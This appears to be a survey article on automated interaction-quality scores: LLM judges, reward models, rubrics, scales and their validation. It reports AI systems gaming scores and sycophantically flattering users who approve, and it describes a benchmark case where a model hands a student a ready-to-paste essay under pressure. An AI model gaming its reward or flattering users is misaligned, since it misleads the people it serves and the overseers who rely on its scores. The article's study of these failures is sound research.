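# Automated scores of human-AI interaction quality: design, validation, gaming and bias

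## What an automated interaction-quality score is

An automated interaction-quality score is a number or label that software assigns to an exchange between a person and an AI system to rate how well it went. Companies that run chatbots rely on these scores because nobody can read millions of conversations and users seldom volunteer a rating. Researchers who study how people use AI have the same problem. Most of the rating software today is a language model.

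In an invented exchange, a woman asks a chatbot how to adapt a cake recipe from a round tin 20 centimetres across to one of 30 centimetres. The chatbot tells her to multiply every ingredient by 1.5. She replies "Perfect, thank you" and presses the thumbs-up button. A language model instructed to grade correctness from 1 to 5 might give this exchange a 2, because the area of a tin grows with the square of its width. She needs 2.25 times the ingredients, and her cake will be a third too thin. A program that looks only at her second message would label her "satisfied", and the company's logs would record the thumbs-up as a positive rating. All three scores work as designed, but the first rates the answer, while the other two rate her opinion of it before she has baked the cake.

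A transcript is the written record of an exchange between a user and an AI system, and each message from either one is a turn. A judge is a language model that takes a transcript and outputs a score or label. A rubric is the set of written criteria that a judge or human rater applies. A construct is what a score is supposed to measure, such as correctness or user satisfaction, and validity is the extent to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that construct. Developers usually check a score by comparing it with human reference labels, which are people's ratings of the same material. Agreement is how closely two raters, human or automated, match in their ratings of the same items.

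User signals are things users do that somebody takes as a sign of quality, such as saying thank you or giving a thumbs-up. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, also counts whether users continue the conversation and whether they return the next day. Explicit signals such as a thumbs-up are easy to interpret but rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed the logs of 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google, and found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6 percent of turns. When a language model judged the tone of the developers' next messages, about 8 percent of turns carried a positive or negative signal, most of them negative.

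A message without a complaint is weak evidence that the user was content, because many unhappy users show little sign of it in what they write. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to detect dissatisfaction from the text of 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Their best methods scored about 33 on a measure where random guessing would score 17.8 and a perfect detector 100.

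### What can be scored

The smallest unit scored is a single reply. Nam and colleagues scored each reply by the tone of the message that followed, from −1 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). They averaged those values to score a conversation, and averaged over four weeks to score a user.

Averaging reply scores is convenient, but it can hide the strong reactions a company would want to see. If nine replies in a conversation draw neutral responses, scored 0, and one draws an outburst, scored −1, the conversation averages −0.1. A conversation with one neutral response and one mild criticism, scored −0.5, averages −0.25 and looks worse. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, argue that a few turns may dominate a person's experience of a conversation, so they score single turns.

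A method that depends on the user's next message cannot score a conversation in which the user wrote only once. This excluded about a third of the conversations in the Google data. The excluded conversations presumably include both users who got what they wanted at the first attempt and users who gave up.

Scores for users are even further removed from any particular reply. In the Google study, developers with a higher average score in one four-week period were somewhat more likely to use the assistant in the next, with a correlation of 0.15. The correlation is statistically detectable but weak, about as expected given that deadlines, habit and rival tools also affect whether someone comes back.

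### Uses, and how much error each can bear

A company that monitors a product mostly wants to know whether something has changed and where to look, so rough scores are enough. The labels in the Google study matched the human label for 75 percent of a sample of turns. That is good enough for a filter that sends odd conversations to an engineer, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check. Even a badly biased score can show trends if the bias stays constant, but the bias can easily change. *IQ-Net* (Ling and Yao, 2020), a paper on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, avoided using the speech recogniser's own confidence values as an input because they could shift from one version of the recogniser to the next. A score that depended on them would have changed with the software, regardless of users' experience.

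Comparing two models places a stricter requirement on a score, because its errors must affect both models equally. Suppose 70 of every 100 replies from model A are good and 72 from model B, and a judge gets one reply in ten wrong at random. On average, it will pass 66 of A's replies and 67.6 of B's, which narrows the gap but keeps the order right. If the judge is also biased towards A's style and passes three more of A's replies per hundred, A comes out ahead at 69. Random error makes the comparison less precise, and collecting more data can average it out, but more data won't remove a bias towards one model.

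The Meta study shows that average scores can work well when their bias is small. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a reply would receive a "Love" reaction (a heart emoji), then averaged its predictions on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts for each of ten versions of Meta's chatbot. The averages correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of Love reactions in live tests. This is strong evidence that the score can rank versions by how often users will react with Love, but it doesn't show that the prediction for any single reply is accurate, and Love reactions reflect only a small part of quality.

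Usage research often reports the level of a score as a finding, so an error in the score is also an error in the finding. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier that labels exchanges Good, Bad or Unknown based on signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. Good exchanges were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. If the classifier detects satisfaction more reliably than dissatisfaction, both ratios are too high, though the rise between them may still be real.

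*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise chatbot answers, also used a language model to label the user's next message. One human coder then reviewed 200 flagged messages for each of two labels. An estimated 89% of flags were correct for users who checked an answer, and 92% for users who challenged it. Because the audit covered only flagged messages, it can't show how many the model missed, which is also needed to estimate how common checking is.

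Training is the most demanding use. Here the score stops being a report on the system and becomes the thing that shapes it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure in plain terms: the company gives the model a prompt, has it write several responses, rates them according to a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. People cannot rate responses fast enough for this, so developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts human preferences, and use its output as the rating. The usual raw material is a large set of comparisons in which an annotator saw two responses and picked the better one. The reward model gives each response a number r, and a common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two numbers into a predicted preference:

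P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 percent chance that an annotator will prefer A. If A's score is higher by 1, the predicted chance is 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the annotators' choices. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them, and a score of 2.3 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

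A score can also be trained on single replies instead of comparisons. Han and colleagues trained their Love predictor on a million replies, each with a record of whether it had received a heart. Only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages receive one, so they raised the share to 10 percent in the training data to give the model enough positive cases to learn from. When they trained new versions of the chatbot, they combined this predictor with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The predictor had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, helpfulness 0.7 and safety 0.3.

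The roles of judges and reward models overlap. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, separates pairwise judges, which compare two responses, from reward models, which score each response alone. But a judge can also score one response at a time, and *FairJudge* (2026) describes judges as tools for both evaluation and preference training. Training on scores from either a judge or a reward model pushes a system towards whatever the score rewards, including mistakes. Gaming is a rise in the score without a rise in the quality it stands for, whether deliberate or a by-product of training.

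### From dialogue metrics to language-model judges

The idea is older than chatbots of the current kind. In the 1990s researchers at AT&T were building telephone systems that answered questions about, for example, train times, and they had no principled way to choose between a system that made fewer mistakes and one that got to the point faster. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed to let users settle the matter. Their formula is:

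Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ is task success. It compares the facts that user and system exchanged (departure city, time and so on) with the facts the task required, using kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Each cᵢ measures something that should be low, such as the number of utterances or the number used to repair misunderstandings. N converts each quantity to its distance from the mean in standard deviations, so that seconds and utterances can be added together. The weights α and wᵢ come from a linear regression, which finds the values that best predict users' answers to a satisfaction survey. The formula can then predict satisfaction from the logs without further surveys, which makes it an automated score in the sense used here.

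The paper illustrates this with invented data for sixteen users and two systems. The regression gives task success a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances a weight of 0.78. For a stretch of dialogue in which success is 0.71 standard deviations above the mean and repairs are 0.72 above it, performance is 0.40 × 0.71 − 0.78 × 0.72, or −0.28. Over whole dialogues, the first system has the higher average success, 0.83 against 0.66, but it scores −0.44 and the second system 0.44, because the first system's dialogues contain far more repairs. The difference falls short of conventional statistical significance, but the example shows that when a score is fitted to user satisfaction, a system with lower task success can score higher. Walker and colleagues warned against applying the weights to other systems or tasks without testing them again.

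PARADISE needs a task with a known list of facts to exchange, which a request for a poem or for advice about a quarrel doesn't have. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that practitioners now use the framework much less because sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it.

It also rated systems, and could not follow a call while it was going wrong. In *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011) wanted a score at every point of a dialogue, so that a telephone service could hand a failing call to a human operator. Researchers can't stop real callers after each sentence to ask how satisfied they are, and satisfaction ratings vary a good deal from person to person. So three advanced students rated 200 calls to a bus information line, 4,885 exchanges in all, on a scale from 1 to 5. Every call started at 5, and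 the median of the three ratings became the label. Schmitt and colleagues called the result "Interaction Quality" rather than "user satisfaction" because the users had no say in the ratings. In 21 percent of exchanges, all three students gave different scores. A statistical model using the system's logs predicted the right label 61.6 percent of the time, averaged over the five levels, compared with 20 percent for always guessing the same level.

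Within a few years this score had also become a training target. Ultes, Miehle and Minker (2017) trained a dialogue system using estimated Interaction Quality as the reward instead of task success. In simulation, its performance was similar or better. In the same period, researchers were training neural networks to score chatbot replies. These learned metrics could handle open conversation better than the older method of counting the words a reply shared with a reference answer, but each needed human ratings to learn from.

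Language models removed that requirement, because one could write the criteria in ordinary English and ask the model for a grade. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and reported its best-known figure in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They put 80 two-part questions to six chatbots and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, voted on the same pairs. On answers to the first part, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85 percent of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81 percent of the time.

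Those figures leave out ties. With ties counted, agreement was 66 percent between GPT-4 and humans and 63 percent among humans, where random voting would give 33. Agreement also rose from about 70 percent for chatbots of similar strength to nearly 100 percent when one was far better, so any judge will look good on a test with many lopsided pairs. Zheng and colleagues also reported that judges favoured answers for their position or length. The 85 percent is best read as the result that persuaded people to adopt judges rather than as an estimate of how well a judge performs now, because all the models in that study are long obsolete.

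Predicting which of two answers most people would prefer is fairly easy. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether automated judges could predict how satisfied a particular person was with a particular reply, using 6,474 replies that 90 users had rated from 1 to 5 during their own conversations. Judges with no information about the individual user produced ratings that correlated with the users' own at between 0.13 and 0.21. With a summary of each user's past ratings and preferences, and an adjustment for how generously that user tends to rate, the correlation rose to 0.36. Wang and colleagues recommend their evaluator for screening models before a study with real users and do not offer it as a substitute for one.

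## What "quality" can mean in an exchange with an AI

The woman with the cake recipe got a wrong answer and was pleased with it. Whether that exchange went well depends on what "quality" means. Five constructs cover most of what developers and researchers mean by the word, and a score that measures one of them accurately can be badly wrong about another.

Response quality is how well the AI system's replies meet a rubric in the opinion of a third party, such as a doctor who checks medical advice or a judge that grades correctness. The third party may know more than the user about the subject, but usually knows less about what the user wanted.

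Satisfaction is the user's own opinion of the exchange, at the time or shortly afterwards. Users can't be wrong about whether they feel satisfied, but software that infers satisfaction from a transcript can be, and judges so far infer it poorly.

Task outcome is whether users accomplished what they came to do, weighed against the effort it took. The outcome may not be known until days after the transcript ends, such as whether a cake rises when a user asked for help baking it.

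A person's longer-term interests include health, relationships, knowledge and control over their own life. One exchange may barely affect these, but a habit of similar exchanges might have a larger effect. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a survey of methods for studying people's use of AI over time, lists separate questionnaires for product satisfaction and social functioning, and newer ones for dependence on technology. People answer them about their own lives, and a single transcript contains little of the information they collect.

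Skill in working with AI is the user's ability to state a request, supply the right context, notice errors and decide what to keep. Because this skill belongs to the user, it is easy to overlook when scoring a transcript. A skilled user can get a good result from a mediocre system. If skilled users happen to prefer one of two models, their skill will inflate that model's average score relative to the other's.

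Some evidence suggests that people have stable habits when they work with AI. *KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) recorded 50 professionals working with AI agents on problems from their own jobs, in two sessions of about an hour each, and measured whether each person consulted the AI at regular intervals or in bursts. This measure correlated at 0.59 between a person's two sessions. People who consulted the AI in bursts also tended to work alone for longer before first turning to it, as did people who reported having a clear plan. These findings suggest that a transcript partly reflects the user's way of working, but they don't show which habit is more skilful.

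### Four hard cases

The constructs agree when a competent user asks a simple question and gets a correct answer. They come apart in less convenient cases.

| Case | Response quality | Satisfaction | Outcome and effort | Longer-term interests | Skill with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grateful user gets a wrong medical answer | Low | High | Bad, though quick | Harmed if the user acts on it | Low, if the user could have checked |
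| A user leaves silently after a perfect answer | High | Unknown | Probably good, for little effort | Probably unaffected | Little evidence beyond one clear request |
| A justified refusal angers a user | High, if the rubric credits refusals | Low | Request not met | Often protected | Little evidence |
| A tutor withholds the solution so that the student learns | High for teaching, low for simple helpfulness | Often low at the time | Homework takes longer, learning may improve | Served, if the student learns | Depends on how the student uses the hints |

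Suppose someone rates these cases from 1 to 5. Satisfaction might be 5 for the patient, 1 for the angry user and 2 for the student, with no rating for the user who left, which averages 2.7. Response quality might be 1 for the patient and 5 for each of the other three, which averages 4. Now suppose the chatbot grants the request it should have refused and gives the student the solution. Satisfaction in those two cases rises to 5, while response quality falls to perhaps 1 and 2. Average satisfaction therefore rises from 2.7 to 5, while average response quality falls from 4 to 2.25.

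The scheme also has a gap in how it treats people outside the exchange. Refusing to help a man read his former partner's messages mainly protects the partner, who isn't part of the exchange. A rubric for response quality can take the partner into account, but the other four constructs don't.

### Equal results, unequal effort

Two users can end up with equally good results after very different amounts of work. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, measured this with a formula adapted from PARADISE, the 1997 method that weighed a telephone system's success against the costs of the dialogue:

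Productivity = z(Q) − z(C)

C = user tokens + 0.5 × agent tokens

Q is the quality of the finished product, and C is the cost of the interaction, measured as the user's tokens plus half the agent's. A token is a word or part of a word. The agent's tokens count half because reading is usually faster than writing. If a user writes 200 tokens and the agent writes 1,000, the cost is 700. Like N in PARADISE, z puts quality and cost on a common scale of standard deviations, here within each task. A session with quality 1 standard deviation above average and cost 1.5 above average has a productivity of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

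Imai and colleagues applied the formula to 184 completed sessions in which people worked with an AI agent on travel plans, data tables or summaries of related research, and to 42 sessions in which people analysed a dataset and made a chart. A judge rated the finished products. Among the travel plans in the top quality group, the token count ranged from 854 to 60,324, a factor of about 70.

That factor compares the two most extreme sessions, and some trips may have been harder to plan. Token counts also leave out part of the effort, including the work of checking whether an answer is correct, so the grateful patient's exchange would appear to have taken little effort. Still, in all four tasks, sessions with the same quality rating often differed in token use by a factor of ten or more.

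Whether longer sessions produce better work depends on the task. For summaries of related research, they tended to, with a correlation of 0.55 between cost and quality. For charts the correlation was −0.48, perhaps because something had often gone wrong in the long sessions. Penalising length in every task would therefore lower the scores of good research sessions, while rewarding engagement would favour charting sessions that had gone wrong.

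User ratings didn't reliably reflect users' effort either. If users minded the effort, ratings should have fallen as it rose among sessions of similar quality. Of six measures, only satisfaction in the agent sessions clearly fell (correlation −0.24). In the charting sessions, users' confidence in their work rose with effort (0.41), perhaps because people trust a result more after struggling for it. Two companies testing the same system could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one asked users how satisfied they were and the other asked how confident they felt.

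Imai and colleagues also compared the most and least productive quarters of sessions. In the most productive quarter, the agent asked probing questions in 44 percent of its turns, and users made 0.22 repairs per session. In the least productive quarter, the figures were 27 percent and 0.83. The researchers recommend that agents clarify requests early, which is sensible advice, but this comparison supports it only weakly. Agents asked an average of 1.81 probing questions per session in both groups, so the percentage was higher in the productive group because its sessions were shorter. Repairs also add tokens, which lower productivity by definition.

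What counts as productive tutoring depends on the choice of Q. If Q is the quality of the completed homework, handing over the solution is the most productive thing a tutor can do. Imai and colleagues say that Q should measure something like retention or independent problem solving when the goal is learning, but the transcript contains neither.

### Approval and disempowerment

Longer-term interests are even harder to observe, because most consequences come after the conversation ends. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain did the research. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their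 values.

One of its examples is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, which distorts her beliefs. It might press her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about, which distorts her values. Or she might send a public comment it drafted that misstates her position. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered by this definition. Deferring to an expert doesn't in itself count as disempowerment.

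A transcript seldom shows a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. Anthropic's summary of the research gives an example similar to the grateful patient in the table, in which a user with generic symptoms fears a rare disease. The potential for distorted beliefs is "none" if Claude points out that many conditions share those symptoms and advises seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the diagnosis without caveats.

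The conversations came from one week in December 2025. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation set, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation that people hadn't rated severe.

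The resulting rates are therefore approximate. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those about software development.

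Sharma and colleagues also ran the same classifiers on a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall baseline, which is a concern for any company that trains a model on user approval.

The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. The share of thumbs-up ratings then fell below the baseline for value judgements and actions but stayed above it for beliefs. Users who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases seemed to have acted on it, still rated the conversations favourably.

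Sharma and colleagues are cautious about what these ratings show. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it can't be tied to a particular reply, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Users who give ratings may not be typical. The high ratings might also reflect a lasting wish to defer to the AI rather than a short-term preference that people would later regret.

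The drop in ratings also needs careful interpretation, because the classifier recognised distorted actions partly by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The result for beliefs is more informative. A person who holds a false belief doesn't know it is false, so their rating can't be used to detect it.

### Scoring on the user's behalf

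If users can't always see these harms, someone else has to decide what to look for. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) assembles 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, on topics including health, learning, relationships and money. Each metric describes one behaviour. A model passes 460 of them by showing a desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and the other 349 by avoiding an undesirable one, such as making value judgements for the user.

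A language model plays a teenager or an adult and puts pressure on the tested model for up to six turns. A judge then decides whether the behaviour being tested occurred. The tests used three scenarios for each metric, two age groups and ten models, and produced 48,540 conversations. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7 percent of the relevant tests and avoided undesirable behaviour in 53.1 percent.

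They did worst on learning, at 45.9 and 16.3 percent. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked for a thesis and outline for a psychology paper. Claude Sonnet 5 first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it supplied the whole essay, "ready to paste in". This is the opposite of the tutor case, and a hurried student might well have been delighted with the result.

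Nineteen outside experts checked a sample of the conversations. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3 percent of cases, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.667. If the judge and the experts each say "present" half the time, they will agree on 50 percent of cases by chance. The judge's agreement was 33.3 percentage points above that, or two thirds of the possible 50.

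The experts agreed much less among themselves on some questions. Several of them rated the same conversations for four metrics, and their agreement ranged from 0.538 down to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was lowest on whether a model had supported a learner's own reasoning. A judge can match expert verdicts fairly well even when the experts doubt the test. In assessing whether the example conversations properly tested the metrics, the experts said yes in 20 of 33 assessments, were unsure in ten and said no in three.

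Model rankings also depend on how the metrics are weighted. When every conversation counts equally, GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second at avoiding undesirable behaviour and Claude Sonnet 5 ranks fourth. When every benchmark counts equally, the two swap places. GPT-5.6 Terra is first and DeepSeek V4 Flash last under both schemes, so the choice of weighting can reorder models separated by small differences but not those separated by large ones. An overall rank can also hide a particular strength. GLM-5.2 ranks ninth of ten for desirable behaviour overall but first on a benchmark of support for creativity.

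Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that they measured models' behaviour, not its effects on people. Passing a test of support for autonomy doesn't show that a model makes anyone more autonomous. The scenarios are also stress tests, so the failure rates don't indicate how often models fail in ordinary use.

### Should the user's verdict be final?

If experts can't agree on what good tutoring looks like, there is a case for letting users judge, since they know their own aims and circumstances. A student who asks for a finished outline may already understand the material and have a sick child to look after. Although Sharma and colleagues are concerned about user approval, they hold that people must discover their values for themselves. They warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements, even with good intentions, may itself disempower the user.

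Users also resist flattery somewhat. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies about personal and work conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings rose as replies went from critical to neutral or affirmative, then fell when validation became excessive. Participants found the most flattering replies biased and less reliable.

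But people's authority over their own values doesn't extend to medical facts. The grateful patient wants to be well, so the exchange failed by his own standard. People who resist gross flattery can still be swayed by milder kinds. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's replies about 9 percent higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, and trusted the sycophantic model more. The two findings are compatible if approval rises with validation up to a point and then falls. A system tuned for approval would settle near that point, where its advice may not be best.

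User ratings can miss harms other than factual errors. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that momentary satisfaction is a poor guide to four aspects of well-being: thinking, relationships, emotional life, and a person's sense of identity and agency. In each, the benefit is immediate and affects the rating, while any harm builds up over months. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Since people need expertise to supervise an AI, such a loss would also make their later ratings less trustworthy.

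*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on relationships. Users offered a choice tended to pick a sycophantic AI over neutral and challenging ones, but participants assigned to a sycophantic AI reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. This seemed to be because the AI came closer to making them feel as understood as the people in their lives did. A follow-up with 1,099 people tested another explanation, that flattery turns users against the people they complain about, and found no such effect after a single conversation.

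Defenders of the user's verdict can answer that people often knowingly accept later harm for present benefits, and that some of these harms may never occur. Denton and colleagues themselves describe lasting benefits, including less chronic loneliness among some users of AI companions. Anyone who overrules users must also choose which interests to count and how to weigh them, and ImpactBench shows how contestable those choices are.

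Much of this dispute would be easier to settle if companies asked users again later, when they know more. The patient could judge the advice after seeing a doctor, and the student could judge the tutor after the exam. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) similarly recommends surveys and direct measures of well-being, because what people do on a platform isn't necessarily what they want. Users asked later still decide questions of value for themselves, and they can take more of the consequences into account. But they won't report a false belief they never discover, so someone else has to check the facts even if the user is satisfied.

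## How a transcript is turned into a score

After choosing a construct, a designer has to decide what to rate, which criteria, scale and kind of judge to use, and then how to align the results with human ratings. An invented customer-support conversation shows how much each choice can change the score.

A man tells an online shop's chatbot that his new kettle has arrived with a cracked lid, and asks for another lid. The chatbot tells him how to return the kettle. "I don't want to return it, I just need a lid," he writes. The chatbot apologises, explains that the shop doesn't stock lids, and offers to send a new kettle free on Thursday. He says he'll be away from Wednesday and asks whether the parcel can go to a neighbour. The chatbot changes the address and confirms the delivery. "Great, thanks," he writes, and leaves. When the shop later asks him to rate the three replies from 1 to 5, he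 gives them 2, 3 and 4.

### Choosing the unit

The conversation scores 3 if the shop averages his ratings, 4 if it counts only the last reply, and 2 if it counts only the worst. *BoRP* (2026), a method for evaluating chatbots at scale, uses a rubric prompt that focuses on the last reply, read in the context of the whole conversation. Under that rubric, the useless instructions about returns would matter only as background.

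Labels have the same problem as numbers. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counted a conversation as satisfied if any user message expressed satisfaction and as dissatisfied if any expressed dissatisfaction, so the kettle conversation would get both labels.

Whether the shop should score each reply or the whole conversation depends on what it wants to find out. It needs a score for each reply to detect that its chatbot sends returns instructions to people who don't want to return anything, and a score for each conversation to learn how many customers leave with their problem solved. It should choose between them before it writes any criteria, because "the customer's problem was solved" makes little sense as a test of a first reply.

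### Writing the rubric, or deriving it from data

The shop's support manager could write the rubric by hand. She might ask whether each reply addressed the customer's request, whether the problem was solved by the end, and whether the customer had to repeat himself. If the shop plans to train its chatbot on the score, she also has to word the criteria so that the chatbot can't easily meet them without helping the customer. Her list will cover the failures she expects but may miss others.

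The alternative is to derive the rubric from conversations that somebody has already rated. *BoRP* prompts a language model with one group of high-scoring conversations and one group of low-scoring ones, without explaining the standard behind the scores. The model has to work out what separates the groups and write a rubric with a scale from 1 to 5.

*Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate method developed at Microsoft, SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics). It starts from conversations that users have marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each one, GPT-4 lists up to three ways the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. These lists overlap heavily, so GPT-4 condenses them into ten criteria for satisfaction and ten for dissatisfaction,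 working in batches and carrying its draft from one batch to the next.

The judge then applies the criteria to new conversations. For each criterion it decides whether the behaviour occurs, and if so rates from 1 to 10 how much the behaviour is likely to affect the user's overall satisfaction. A behaviour that doesn't occur gets 0. The score is the sum for satisfaction minus the sum for dissatisfaction:

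R = Σ sᵢ − Σ dⱼ

With ten criteria each for satisfaction and dissatisfaction, R can range from −100 to 100. Shi and colleagues adapted the rubric with minor changes. Their satisfaction criteria include gratitude, praise, learning and positive closure, and their dissatisfaction criteria include factual error, insufficient detail, revision and being ignored. Nearly all the criteria concern how the user reacts, so the woman who thanked a chatbot for a wrong cake recipe would produce a high score.

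Criteria that overlap count the same message twice. In the kettle conversation, the judge might find both gratitude (impact 6) and positive closure (5) in "Great, thanks", and a request for revision (5) in "I just need a lid", giving a score of 11 − 5 = 6. If the judge also decides that the complaint shows the customer felt ignored (7), the score drops to −1. If zero is the cutoff, the label changes from satisfied to dissatisfied, although the conversation is the same.

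Lin and colleagues derived SPUR's rubric from about 400 conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, and then tested it on conversations with the same chatbot. They measured accuracy by F1, which balances false alarms against misses and reaches 100 for a perfect classifier. SPUR scored 75.4, and GPT-4 without a rubric scored 68.3. A reward model from another project scored 52.7, presumably because it had learned the preferences of annotators rather than those of the people in the conversations. But a simple regression on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text, came close to SPUR with 73.3. The rubric's main advantage over the regression in this test was that people could read the reasons for a score.

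The criteria also transferred poorly to other kinds of dialogue. On three collections of booking and recommendation dialogues, rubrics derived from each collection did 13 percent better on average than the Copilot rubric. For a booking assistant, eight of the ten criteria for dissatisfaction were new, and its users were often unhappy because they had to settle for an option they liked less. The kettle shop would do better to derive its own rubric than to borrow one.

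SPUR later proved much weaker at scoring single messages. In *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) used the same three collections but sorted individual user messages into satisfied, neutral and dissatisfied. SPUR's F1 ranged from 32 to 42, compared with 43 to 45 for GPT-4 with three examples in its prompt and 57 to 64 for their own method. They suggest that a method for judging whole conversations may not suit single messages. SPUR also had no neutral label, so they treated a band of scores around zero as neutral.

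Wang and colleagues compared judges' scores with users' own ratings of single replies. Of the five judges given no information about the user, a SPUR-style judge had the lowest correlation, 0.13. This figure makes the judge look worse than it was. The judge gave only two labels, which the researchers converted to ratings of 4 and 3, and two values can't closely follow a five-point scale. It was the best of the five at identifying replies that left users dissatisfied. The test also used a small model, and Lin and colleagues had already found that small models had difficulty scoring the criteria accurately. The evidence supports using SPUR to score whole conversations, with a strong judge and a rubric derived from the same kind of service.

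### Choosing the scale

A yes-or-no check is the easiest format to audit. If the check is whether a reply addressed the man's request, anyone at the shop can confirm that the first one didn't. But the second and third replies both pass, so the check doesn't capture the difference between his 3 and his 4.

A rating from 1 to 5 keeps the difference but is vaguer, since two people who agree about a reply can still disagree about whether it deserves a 3 or a 4. Pairwise choice avoids this because raters only pick the better of two replies. However, the shop then needs a second reply to the same message, and it won't learn whether the better reply is good. It also can't compare the rest of the conversation, because "I don't want to return it" responds to the original reply, not the alternative. Wang and colleagues deal with this by keeping the earlier conversation the same and having each model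 write only the next reply.

Pairwise choices still need criteria. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of replies using a checklist of what the user had said they wanted. GPT-4's choices matched those of human experts 57 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 63 percent of the time. Without the checklist, GPT-4 often chose a model's default reply over one written to suit the user.

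The range of a rating scale also matters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls when one rater is consistently more generous. If a judge gives the kettle replies 3, 4 and 5 and the man gives them 2, 3 and 4, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation is 0.67.

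Agreement between the students' and the models' average scores was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so coarser scoring doesn't explain the higher agreement on 0–5. People or models seem to have used the range differently depending on its endpoints.

The effect is modest and not universal. On answers to open-ended questions from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' test set for chatbots, the 0–10 scale did best, but agreement was poor on all three scales, between 0.47 and 0.57. The choice of judge mattered more. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the students ranged from 0.596 for the weakest model to 0.816 for the strongest.

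Changing scales halfway through a year also makes scores harder to compare. Li and colleagues had a model rate the same MT-Bench answers on all three scales and converted the scores to a common range, but agreement between the scales averaged only 0.74. They didn't test yes-or-no checks or pairwise choices, so their results favour 0–5 only over longer numerical scales.

### Prompting or training the judge

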